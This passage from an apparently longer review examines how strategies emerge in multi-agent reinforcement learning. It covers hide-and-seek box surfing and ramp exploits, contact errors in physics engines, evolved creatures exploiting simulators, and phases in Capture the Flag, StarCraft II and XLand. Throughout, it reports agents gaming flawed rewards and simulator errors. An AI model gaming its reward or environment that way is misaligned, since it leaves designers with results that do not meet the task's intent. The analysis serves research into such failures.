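Surfing depends on how agents move and how they grab things. To move, an agent chooses a horizontal force, and the simulator applies it directly to the agent's body. A person walking gets a similar force by pushing back against the floor, but the simulator applies the force even when the agent isn't touching the ground. When an agent grabs an object, the simulator fixes the distance and angle between the two until the agent lets go. An agent on the floor can therefore drag a box. An agent on top of a box can also grab it, and when the agent moves forwards, the box moves with it.

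This wouldn't work in reality. A person standing on a box can push it forwards only by pushing their own body backwards equally hard, and the two forces cancel out. In the simulator, nothing receives the opposite push. Suppose an agent of mass m applies a force F while holding on to the box beneath it, which has mass M, and the coefficient of friction between box and floor is μ. Once moving, the pair accelerates at

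a = F/(m + M) − μg

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the agent drags the box from the floor instead, and has no friction of its own, the last term shrinks to μgM/(m + M). Riding is harder than dragging only because the agent's weight presses the box onto the floor, so an agent that can drag a box easily can probably ride it too.

The seeker gets onto the box from a locked ramp because, as Quanta Magazine reports, the boxes are too high to climb without one. Riding the box also lets the seeker see over walls. Seekers earn reward for seeing hiders, so the height may help even before the seeker reaches the fort.

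After the hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, the seekers could still climb them, but the ramps were too far from the fort to get them inside. The seekers solved this by surfing, in which they climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort.

Locking every box works because the simulator holds a locked box in position however hard an agent pushes, and seekers can't undo the hiders' locks. But a seeker needs only one free box. If the hiders have a 90% chance of locking each box, independently of the others, they lock all of them in 73% of games with three boxes but only 39% of games with nine. The defence may therefore become effective slowly even while hiders steadily get better at locking boxes.

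### Boundary and ramp exploits

Packt Hub lists four surprising behaviours from OpenAI's announcement of the experiment, including box surfing and endless running. In its account of endless running, the hiders carried a box as they fled, which they learned to do only "in rare cases". Dharna and colleagues also report this behaviour, but with the hiders fleeing behind a movable wall. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the game.

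The other two exploits involve ramps. Hiders learned to remove ramps from the play area. Dharna and colleagues explain that if a hider pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, the ramp would go through the wall. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The Sociable also reports this behaviour, quoting OpenAI's posts from September 2019.

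| Exploit | Side | What makes it possible | Possible counter-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Seekers | Agents can push themselves without touching the ground | Lock every box |
| Endless running | Hiders | The arena has no boundary | None found |
| Ramp removal | Hiders | An error lets a ramp pass through a wall | Probably none |
| Ramp launch | Seekers | A ramp hits a wall at a particular angle | Lock the ramps (inferred) |

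Box surfing and endless running are permitted moves with unforeseen consequences. The simulator correctly calculates the motion that its rules imply, so a more precise calculation would give the same result. Ramp removal relies on a numerical error, because no rule of the game lets objects pass through walls. Shortening the simulator's time step or improving its treatment of collisions should make it harder or impossible. Either change would also help classify the ramp launch, for which OpenAI gives no mechanism. The seeker may be sliding up the slope at speed, or a numerical error in the collision may be adding energy that throws it into the air.

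### How contact errors arise

A physics engine moves objects in small time steps, typically a few thousandths of a second long. During a step, two solid objects can end up partly inside each other, and the engine then pushes them apart. MuJoCo, the engine used for hide-and-seek, spreads this correction over several steps. PhysX, another widely used engine, corrects the overlap within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the designers can set.

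*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of tests for robot-control models, found that the difference can be large. In one test, a robot had to put a can in a basket. PhysX sometimes threw the can out, in one case raising its speed from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step. The median overlap between can and basket was 21.5 millimetres. Removing that much overlap in one step of 4 milliseconds requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

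In the cases the researchers traced, the parts that PhysX reported as overlapping were actually a median of 15 millimetres apart. A fixed threshold in its collision calculation caused errors with small pieces of thin walls. When the researchers placed the can in the basket in 300 positions, without a robot, PhysX threw it out in 91% of them. MuJoCo did so in 5% with its default settings, but in 42% when set to correct overlaps faster.

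Softer contacts make such explosions less likely, but a strong, steady push can then hold one object partly inside another. This may be how the hiders got ramps through walls. Once a ramp is far enough into the wall, the shortest way out can be on the other side.

In these tests, the errors mostly hurt the robots' performance. LingBot-VA, one of the control models, failed 44 times on the five tasks where the problem was most common, and 40 of those failures included a contact error. Contact errors also occurred in 19 of its successes, some of which probably succeeded because the can landed back in the basket. The tests covered models that had finished training, so a lucky throw had no effect on later behaviour. If the same thing had happened during reinforcement learning, the model might have learned from the reward to throw the can.

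### Exploits in digital evolution

Researchers knew about such exploits long before hide-and-seek. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and alter the designs that score best. Several concern the virtual creatures that the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved in the early 1990s. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a reel of "bloopers" showing some of the unexpected ways they cheated.

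Some of Sims's swimming creatures moved at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. The simulator at first used the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, without friction, this multiplies the energy E at every step:

E(next) = (1 + ω²h²) × E

Here h is the length of a step in seconds, and ω is how fast a part swings, in radians per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings about once every six seconds (ω = 1) gains 1% in energy each second. A part that swings about three times a second (ω = 20) gains 4% at every step, so its energy grows about fiftyfold in a second. An error too small to notice in slow movements can therefore add a lot of energy to fast ones.

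Other creatures gained energy from collisions. When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. In a later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for soft robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed the undersides back up, and the resulting vibration moved the robots along. To prevent this, the researchers increased damping, raised the minimum size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

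A strategy can also be unintended without exploiting the physics. Sims first measured walking by a creature's average speed over ten simulated seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling is realistic, so the fault was in the measure. Sims fixed it by letting each creature fall before the scoring began. Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction between flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment, but call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

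### From accident to strategy

For an exploit to emerge, the simulator must allow an unintended action, and an agent must happen to try it while exploring. The action must then earn enough extra reward for training to make it more likely. None of this depends on whether the action is realistic, so PPO reinforces a seeker for surfing on a box in the same way as for climbing a ramp.

An exploit's effect on the sequence depends on whether the opponent can counter it. Hiders could counter surfing by locking the boxes, so the exploit added two phases. Seekers had no counter to endless running, so the sequence stopped there. If hiders had reliably removed both ramps, the sequence would probably have ended at ramp defence, because seekers would have had no way to start surfing. The hiders in the main experiment went on to face surfing, so ramp removal can't have been their usual defence.

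An agent that trains alone has no opponent to stop it from using an exploit. This is a particular problem in learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict what will happen next in a physical world. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined policies trained in such networks to control a four-legged robot. The networks had learned from 10,000 recorded moments of walking, none of which included a fall. In several of the networks, the policies fell in at most one of 512 simulated episodes. In a conventional physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

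The failed policies had moved into situations where the networks' predictions were unreliable. Their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original researchers' policy. A learned simulator can thus be accurate on recordings of ordinary behaviour and still be useless for training, because training rewards a policy for exploiting the simulator's errors.

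### Timing and recurrence

Exploits can appear early. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero. Applying too much force is easy to discover and needs no earlier skill.

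Box surfing emerged late because it is hard to discover by chance and depends on earlier phases. Endless running needs only the ability to run while holding something, so it could emerge near the start of training. Ramp removal requires a precise angle, and hiders gain nothing from it until seekers use ramps. No one has published onset times for endless running, ramp removal, or the ramp launch.

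Surfing emerged in several variants of the experiment as well as in the main one, which is some evidence that it recurs. The only information on how often the other exploits occur is that endless running was rare, and it isn't clear whether this means rare among runs or rare among games. Three seeds are too few to reliably find occasional exploits. An exploit that appears in one run in ten would be absent from all three seeds 73% of the time.

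Very different learning methods can also exploit the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning algorithm that trained a simulated humanoid to move in as many ways as possible. The humanoid lay down and propelled itself with its hips, keeping its feet off the ground almost all the time. An evolutionary algorithm had earlier produced a six-legged robot that flipped over and also moved without using its feet. Such parallels suggest that whether an exploit recurs depends partly on how easy the environment makes it, not only on the luck of a particular run.

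### Repairs and their side effects

The −10 penalty for leaving the play area can deter endless running only if it applies repeatedly. A hider can earn at most 144 in an episode, so one that ran away and stayed hidden would still earn up to 134 after a single penalty. At −10 per step, it would lose ten times what it gains by staying hidden.

Penalties can also affect behaviour that the designers did not mean to discourage. In the food-protection game, a penalty for going near the walls delayed the trapping strategy. In hide-and-seek, the boundary penalty may discourage seekers from retrieving a ramp that hiders have pushed out of the arena, so fixing one exploit could make another harder to counter. In the quadrant arena, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking objects outside as well as for leaving. The penalty for taking objects outside matters more there because hiders can't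 lock ramps and so have more reason to get rid of them.

Baker and colleagues left the rule behind box surfing in place. Letting agents push themselves only when they are touching the floor would prevent surfing, but it would also stop them from climbing ramps, and the sequence would probably end at fort building. If ramps and boxes counted as floor, surfing would still work. A more realistic fix would apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on. The forces on a surfer and its box would then cancel out, while a locked ramp would stay in place. But an unlocked ramp might slide backwards under a climbing seeker, which could delay ramp use.

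Fixing one exploit sometimes leads to another. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, so some scored well by being tall. He switched to measuring how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Evolution then produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. In another project, physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms found that evolution had put all the atoms in the same place. After they patched their model, evolution produced a different violation of physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

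Changing the environment can prevent exploits more reliably than penalizing them. In an experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent AI then took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this. A penalty would have left the shortcut open and worked only if it was large enough to deter the agents.

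But restrictions may also rule out solutions that work. Training for humanoid robots usually ends an episode when the torso drops too low, which saves computing time and makes learning more stable. The humanoid that moved on its hips appeared only after the researchers removed this limit.

### Flaw or innovation

In their paper, OpenAI's Baker and colleagues list surfing among the agents' exploits of "small inaccuracies" in the environment and call for ways to avoid such unwanted behaviour. OpenAI also wrote, in a post quoted by The Sociable, that the agents used tools "to break our simulated physics". But Baker and colleagues also count surfing as one of their six phases, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting to see.

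Dharna and colleagues describe surfing as exploiting a bug in the physics simulator, and say that the designers wanted strategies that a human might try. "Bug" seems the wrong word, because the simulator worked as specified. The designers had chosen a simple way to move agents and overlooked what it would let an agent do on top of a box. Ramp removal is a much better example of exploiting a bug.

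Lehman and colleagues argue that such behaviour can be called creative. They use a standard definition that requires an invention to be original and effective, and surfing meets it. They also argue that exploits can help researchers by exposing hidden faults in a simulator. The agents do not distinguish between rules that the designers intended and rules that they overlooked.

Surfing supports the researchers' claim that competition can produce a long series of strategies and counter-strategies, because both teams played under the same rules and the hiders found an answer. It is poor evidence for their other claim, that competition leads to physically grounded skills, because a real robot that climbed onto a box and tried to push itself forwards would not move. Only the first four phases support that claim.

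## Capture the Flag and other team games

Most of the phases in hide-and-seek involve boxes and ramps that one side can use and the other can lock. Capture the Flag has no objects to build with, so players' strategies are mostly about where to go and whom to follow or chase. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play the game and divided their training into three phases. These phases are harder to explain than those of hide-and-seek because both the agents' rewards and their opponents changed during training.

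### The game and the population

Two teams of two play for five minutes on a map that changes from game to game. Each team has a flag at its base. To score, a player touches the opponents' flag, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be at their base. Players can tag opponents, who return to their own base after a delay. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying, and the team that owns the flag can return it to base by touching it.

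The game is a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Each agent controls one player and sees only that player's view, as an image of 84 × 84 pixels. It chooses one of 540 combinations of movements 15 times a second, or 4,500 times per game. Some agents trained on indoor mazes and others on hilly outdoor maps.

The researchers trained 30 agents together, each with its own network, for about 450,000 games. To set up a game, the algorithm picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar skill. If p is the first agent's estimated chance of beating another agent, the other agent's weight in the draw was proportional to

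exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6

An agent evenly matched with the first was about five times as likely to join the game as one the first agent would beat 80% of the time. The algorithm split the four players into teams at random, so agents had to adapt to changing teammates as well as opponents.

### Rewards that evolve

Agents that received a reward only for the final result learned nothing. One reason is the discount factor of 0.99 per step, which makes a reward at the end of the game almost worthless at the start (0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁰). The researchers therefore rewarded agents for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or letting the opponents score. They did not fix how much each event was worth. Each agent had its own table of weights, w, and its reward at step t was

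r(t) = w(ρ(t))

where ρ(t) is the event that occurred at that step. The initial weights were random, with sizes between 0.1 and 10.

Training had two loops. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning adjusted an agent's network to earn as much of this internal reward as possible. In the outer loop, population-based training searched for reward weights that made the agent's team more likely to win. Periodically, the algorithm compared an agent with another member of the population. If the agent's estimated chance of winning was below a threshold, it copied the other's network, reward weights, and settings such as the learning rate. Each copied reward weight had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The agent then played at least 1,000 games before it could change this way again.

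Copying affects the timing of new strategies. In the exponential model, the first discovery among 30 independent agents takes, on average, a thirtieth as long as a discovery by a single agent. Copying could then spread the new strategy without each agent having to learn it. However, agents that copy one another become more alike and stop searching independently. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation of their method.

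Early in training, agents gave a large reward weight to picking up the opponents' flag. This weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents score both doubled.

Some of these changes may not have helped the agents win. Four increases of 20% double a weight (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Rounds of copying were at least 1,000 games apart, so a line of agents could go through at most about 450 rounds, which would change any one weight about 22 times. If their directions were random, 22 changes would at least double or halve a weight about half the time. A weight could also spread only because it belonged to an agent with a strong network. Averaging over the 30 agents wouldn't remove this effect, since many inherited their weights from the same ancestor.

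### What the agents learned and when

The agents first learned about their own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. They learned about tagging and their teammate's situation later. This order fits the rules, because a player needs to find both bases to score but can sometimes score without tagging anyone or getting help from a teammate.

Jaderberg and colleagues describe three behaviours whose frequency changed during training. Camping in the opponents' base, where a player waits for the flag to reappear, emerged early. Following a teammate became very common midway through and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

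The agents also changed how they used memory. By the end of training, they mostly recalled what they had seen at the entrances to the two bases, which probably helped them find their way around new maps.

The agents overtook strong human players after about 180,000 games, according to a graph in *Capture the Flag* (2019), DeepMind's summary of the work by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues. At 200,000 games, the agents' behaviour was more like that of humans than at any other stage of training the researchers compared. More than half of training remained, and the later changes made the agents' play less like that of humans.

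### Measuring knowledge and behaviour

To find out what information the agents' networks contained, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the player had the flag. They asked each question about five moments, from slightly before the present to slightly after it, which gave 200 features. For each feature, they trained a linear probe, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the activity in the agent's network. They scored each probe by how often it gave a higher value to a random situation where the answer was yes than to one where it was no, so guessing would score 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% for the fully trained agent and 70% for an agent trained by ordinary self-play.

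A successful probe shows that the network contains the information in a simple form, but not that the agent uses it. The onset time also depends on the criterion. Some knowledge was already spread across many artificial neurons after 45,000 games, but no single neuron represented it until around 200,000 games.

Jaderberg and colleagues identified behaviours without needing a list of strategies. They cut games into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step with 56 yes-or-no features, including the player's room, the state of the flags and which other players were visible. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted 400,000 clips into 32 groups. The researchers interpreted groups as behaviours such as camping or home defence. Changes in how often each group occurred during training show how an agent's play changed.

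Unexpected behaviour is easier to notice this way than with the eight statistics for boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek, but the choice of features still limits what the method can find. For example, none of the 56 features records a player's height above the ground, so an exploit that launched players into the air might not form its own group. The researchers also chose the number of groups, and with fewer, camping and home defence might have counted as one behaviour.

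The clips came from games against medium-skill scripted bots that didn't learn, so a change in the clips reflects a change in the agents and not in their opponents. But these games could miss a behaviour that appeared only in response to other trained agents.

### Why the phases are not a chain of counter-strategies

In each phase of hide-and-seek after fort building, one side learns to counter what the other has just learned. The behaviours in Capture the Flag can occur side by side. In one illustrated game, a fully trained agent follows its teammate, camps in the opponents' base and defends its own. The Capture the Flag phases describe changes in how often agents do these things, and the researchers give no rule for where one phase ends and the next begins.

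The behaviours also don't depend on one another as forts and ramps do. Camping can work whether or not the opponents follow their teammates. Jaderberg and colleagues report that agents followed teammates less as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. Two players who stay together can't attack and defend at the same time, so following probably became less useful because teammates had learned to take different roles, not because opponents had learned to counter it.

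Home defence looks the most like a counter-strategy, since it becomes more valuable as opponents get better at stealing the flag. But it became more common as the agents' internal penalty for letting the opponents score increased. There are two plausible explanations:

- Stronger attackers made defence more useful, and population-based training then favoured agents with a larger penalty.
- The penalty grew first, perhaps partly by chance, and reinforcement learning then taught the agents to avoid it by defending.

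Both explanations could be true, and they can't be separated using the published curves. Researchers could test this by copying a population midway through training, then fixing the reward weights in one copy and letting them evolve in the other. If home defence returned in both, further changes to the weights would not be necessary for it. They could also give new agents the late weights from the start to see whether home defence emerged early. Hide-and-seek doesn't have this problem because its rewards stayed the same throughout training.

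Jaderberg and colleagues saw camping only in agents whose networks had both a fast part, which updated at every step, and a slow part, which updated less often and helped the agent plan over longer periods. This early phase may therefore depend as much on the network as on the game.

Capture the Flag allows counter-strategies. In one test, two professional game testers played repeatedly against a pair of trained agents on a single complex map. After six hours, the testers could win consistently by studying the routes the agents used most and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. The agents had trained on changing maps, so learning a counter-strategy that worked on just one map would have helped them little. This may be part of why their training produced general habits instead of a series of specific counter-strategies.

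### One population is one run

The 30 agents played with and copied one another, so they count as one run, not 30 repetitions. The supplement to the 2018 paper describes separate experiments on indoor and outdoor maps, but does not mention training a second population with the same settings. DeepMind's 2019 summary also shows the progress of a single population.

The phases could therefore be typical of this method or specific to one population. A single run gives a lower bound of only 5% on the share of runs that would follow the same order, by the same calculation that gave 37% for three matching runs of hide-and-seek. Comparing the indoor and outdoor populations would be a useful start, but the researchers don't report whether the same behaviours rose and fell in both.

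### Phases in other games

Researchers have reported phases in several other games with many learning agents. StarCraft II matches are one against one, and the resource game has no teams, but both show how other changes during training can affect these phases.

| Game | Reported sequence | Runs behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Camping, following a teammate, renewed home defence | One population |
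| Humanoid football | Chasing the ball, then team play | Three populations |
| Dota 2 | Early group fights, then building up the strongest heroes | One, plus a second with no reported sequence |
| StarCraft II | Risky early attacks, then economic strategies | One league; a later league had a different design |
| Shared resource game | Plenty, depletion, then recovery through conflict | Number not given |

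Of these team games, football has the most training runs. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained simulated humanoids to play two against two. The researchers set part of the order in which the agents learned skills by having them first imitate recordings of human movement, then practise drills such as dribbling and shooting, and only then play matches.

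The players' behaviour in matches developed in two phases. During the first 1.5 billion steps, or about a day of training, they learned to get up, run and win the ball, and teammates increasingly crowded around it. Teammates then began to divide the work, with one going for the ball while the other often ran ahead for a pass. By the end of training, at 80 billion steps, 6% of touches were passes of five metres or more.

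This order probably comes from the skills each behaviour requires, since a pass is of little use to a player who can't stay upright or control the ball, whatever the opponents do. The rewards may also have contributed, because agents earned extra reward for moving towards the ball but none for passing. As in Capture the Flag, population-based training adjusted the reward weights, so agents were adapting to changing rewards as well as changing opponents.

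Liu and colleagues trained three separate populations of 16 agents, and all three reached a similar level. They report one approximate turning point rather than an onset time for each population, so the result is better evidence about the final standard of play than about timing.

Without the influence of the drills, the three populations learned different ways of playing. Two moved around the pitch by rolling on the floor. The third learned to run, but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with its hands. The populations had the same rules and training method but different random starting points, so chance affected what they learned. This is good evidence of path dependence, unless longer training would have brought the three together. With the drills, all three avoided these local optima.

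The evidence from Dota 2, a game between teams of five, is less precise. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five at first preferred large group fights to gathering resources. It won quickly if it got ahead, but could not recover if it fell behind. Later it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes and avoided fights when it was losing, although it still relied heavily on group battles. This account comes from human players' comments, and the researchers say that the system's playing style is difficult to analyse rigorously and that the reward probably influenced it.

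OpenAI Five was trained in a single ten-month run, during which its developers made more than 20 major changes to the game, the network or the training process, carrying over what the agents had learned. A change in style could therefore have resulted from a new version of the game or a newly available action. The developers later trained a second agent from scratch with the final settings, and it won over 98% of its games against the first. That run would be a cleaner test of the order in which strategies emerge because its rules didn't change, but Berner and colleagues don't describe how the agent's style developed.

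Training in StarCraft II, in which players gather resources and build armies, produced something closer to a series of counter-strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a 14-day league whose agents played one another while new competitors joined. Early agents favoured risky attacks at the start of the game. As new competitors learned to beat older ones, agents moved to other strategies, such as building extra workers for a stronger economy.

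The agents began by imitating human games, so they may have known both the early attacks and many of the replies before they first competed. If so, the order in which strategies appeared shows which known strategies won, not how long new ones took to discover. DeepMind also gave agents individual goals, such as beating a particular competitor or building more of a certain unit, and adjusted these goals during training.

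In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report on a later league that ran for 44 days with 12 learning agents. Three agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, so the designers built the search for counter-strategies into the training. The mix of army units changed over time, and recent agents largely dominated older ones, with little sign of cycling. This league covered all three of the game's playable races, while the first covered only one, so it doesn't repeat the earlier experiment.

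In the resource game, by contrast, the agents' rewards stayed the same. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) had agents collect apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot with more than four apples around it has a 10% chance of growing a new one. The chance is 1% with one or two apples nearby and zero with none. Agents can also tag one another, which removes the tagged agent from the game for 25 steps but earns no direct reward.

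For about 900 episodes, apples remained plentiful and the agents learned not to tag each other. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples, and at the lowest point they collected less than half as many as when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered as agents learned to tag their rivals. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled tagging, agents continued to use up the apples much earlier in each episode.

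Tagging emerged for a reason similar to that of ramp defence. It had no benefit while there were enough apples for everyone, and it became useful only because the other agents had learned to harvest quickly. The timing is less certain, because the training method gradually reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 10%. Agents that act less randomly harvest faster, so this schedule may have affected when the apples began to run out.

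Perolat and colleagues also found that learning a strategy first could bring a lasting advantage on some maps. Where walled regions had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples. The other agents eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer than the rest. On maps where regions had more entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

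## XLand, where the tasks change as well as the opponents

The agents in Capture the Flag played one game throughout training. In XLand, a simulated world from DeepMind, the rules change from one episode to the next, and the training system chooses them to suit the agent's current abilities. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes this world and the agents trained in it. A new behaviour can appear in XLand because the opponents or the tasks have changed, or because the agent learned it from a predecessor.

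### Goals made from simple relations

A task in XLand consists of a world, a game and the policies of the other players. A program randomly generates the world, a landscape of floors, ramps and movable objects. A grid of 9 × 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes. Each player sees the world from its own position, can carry objects and has one of two gadgets. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point.

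The game gives each player a goal, built from four relations: being near something, being on a floor, seeing something and holding something. A statement such as "I am holding the purple sphere" is either true (1) or false (0) at any moment. A goal offers one or more options, and each option is a list of statements that must all be true. The reward in state s is

r(s) = max over options (min over the statements in each option)

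An agent earns a reward of 1 on each step in which every statement in at least one option is true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so an agent can earn at most 900. With about 200 possible statements and three options of three statements each, there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

Hide-and-seek needs only one statement per player:

- Seeker's goal: see(me, opponent)
- Hider's goal: not(see(opponent, me))

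At each step, the seeker earns a reward if it can see the hider, and otherwise the hider earns one. The conflict is the same as in OpenAI's game, but this game has no preparation time, and frozen objects come loose after five seconds. A hider therefore can't lock itself into a fort for the rest of the episode, and there is little reason to expect the six phases seen in OpenAI's game.

Agents receive their own goal as input, but not their reward or the other player's goal. They have to judge from what they see whether they have succeeded.

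### Choosing tasks by performance

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The training system therefore tries out each proposed task first. The agent plays ten episodes, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task enters training only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent rarely gets a high score.
- The agent usually beats the control policy by a certain margin.
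- The control policy scores poorly.

In one example from Stooke and colleagues, the agent must beat the control policy by more than 2 points in all ten episodes. If its chance of doing so in a single episode is q, the task meets this condition with probability q¹⁰, which is 3% when q is 0.7, 35% when q is 0.9 and 60% when q is 0.95. A gradual improvement in skill can therefore bring a whole class of tasks into training quite suddenly. A task in which the agent never scores can't enter, so the agent must first learn the necessary skills on easier tasks.

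The thresholds also change during training. The researchers used population-based training to adjust them, as Jaderberg and colleagues did with the rewards in Capture the Flag. When a copy of a better agent replaces a weaker one, the copy keeps the better agent's network and current training tasks but starts with slightly different thresholds.

### Five generations

Stooke and colleagues trained five populations in sequence and called each one a generation. In the first two, they rewarded agents whenever their goal changed from unsatisfied to satisfied or back. An agent that had put a sphere on the right floor could get more reward by taking it off again. This encouraged agents to explore but gave them no reason to keep their goal satisfied. The last three generations received the ordinary reward.

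The best agent of each generation became the teacher for the next, joined the pool of other players, and helped set the standard for scoring agents during training. For the first 4 billion steps, training pushed the new agents' action probabilities towards the teacher's, a method called distillation.

The researchers measured progress on a fixed set of test tasks that the agents had never trained on. A score of 100% on a task means that an agent did as well as the best mix of a fixed group of reference agents.

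| Result on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The early generations learned to score something on most tasks, and the later ones learned to score well. The researchers largely imposed this order through their choice of rewards. They also selected the best agent in each of the first two generations by the share of tasks in which it scored at all, and in later generations by how well it scored. The tasks in which the final agent never scored were ones that a human couldn't solve either.

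From the third generation on, the filter selected stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, although nobody had programmed these trends. Removing the filter from a setup like that of the third generation lowered the score at the 10th percentile by about 65%. Agents that started from scratch with neither the filter nor the exploration reward learned nothing useful.

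### Behaviours that emerged

In one test, an agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it found a correct arrangement and stopped. Since it couldn't observe its reward, stopping suggests that it recognised success.

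A single episode is weak evidence, but the activity in the agent's network also supports this interpretation. The researchers could tell from that activity whether the agent was in a rewarding state, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of a fifth-generation agent during training, one every 10 billion steps, and had them all play one another. In one test, a version of Chicken, a player gains by dominating an opponent who gives way, but neither gains if both try to dominate. Later copies cooperated more when they played against themselves, but they were more likely to dominate very early copies, perhaps because cooperation requires two capable players.

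In another test, hide-and-seek, fourth-generation hiders moved about erratically, while fifth-generation hiders moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp and to the far side of a platform. Fourth-generation seekers stood still once they saw the hider, but fifth-generation seekers kept following it.

When the researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium among the 13 copies, hiders and seekers seemed to take turns improving. At first the best hiders came from later and later copies, while the earliest copy remained the best seeker. Then the seekers improved while the hiders did not, and the improvement switched sides several more times.

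The copies had never trained against one another, and hide-and-seek was not among the training games. During training, the agent's co-players came only from earlier generations and had stopped learning. So although the alternation looks like an arms race, it can't have the same cause as ramp defence, which hiders learned because the seekers they were training against had begun to climb. Stooke and colleagues think the agent learned the skills in other games, including ones in which a player had to see an opponent who was pursuing some other goal.

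Chance could also produce some alternation. If a coin toss decided which one of the two roles improved between each copy and the next, the improvement would switch roles 5.5 times on average over the 12 tosses. Alternating progress is therefore weak evidence of counter-strategies unless the two sides trained against each other.

### Separating opponents, tasks and inheritance

Each of the three possible sources of order suggests a different experiment.

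| Source | How it can produce a sequence | What to hold fixed in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | A strategy becomes useful when opponents change | The opponents' policies |
| Task selection | A task enters training when the agent has the skills for it | The mix of tasks |
| Inheritance | A new generation begins with its teacher's habits | The teacher |

XLand combines all three sources, whereas OpenAI's hide-and-seek had only the first, because its arenas came from the same random mix throughout. The experiment without the task filter shows that the filter affected the final score, but Stooke and colleagues did not record whether it changed the order in which behaviours appeared.

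The XLand paper includes one example of task selection working alone. To create varied landscapes, the researchers trained a single agent whose goal was always to get near a yellow object. Training began in an open room. An algorithm repeatedly altered the existing worlds and kept a new one if the agent succeeded at least once, but less than half the time, in 100 episodes. As the agent improved, the worlds became harder to navigate, even though there was no opponent or teacher. The rule admits quite difficult worlds, because an agent that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 episodes.

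*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's later Adaptive Agent (AdA), which learned to solve unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts in a version of XLand where objects can combine into new ones. In single-player training, the researchers compared a filter similar to XLand's with a method that stores the tasks on which the agent has the highest estimated regret. Both methods selected simpler tasks first and harder ones later, though neither measured difficulty directly. Tasks can therefore become progressively harder during training even when the agent has no opponents.

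However, the order of the tasks doesn't necessarily show the order in which the agent learned new strategies. The AdA researchers measured features of the tasks, such as the number of rules, but not the order of the strategies. They also used a single seed for each method because they had seen little variation between seeds. If they were comparing scores, runs could still have reached similar scores through different sequences of behaviour.

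Some order may remain even without an opponent, a task filter or a teacher to produce it. Elliott and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese with none of the three, and it still went through phases.

### How a teacher passes on accidents

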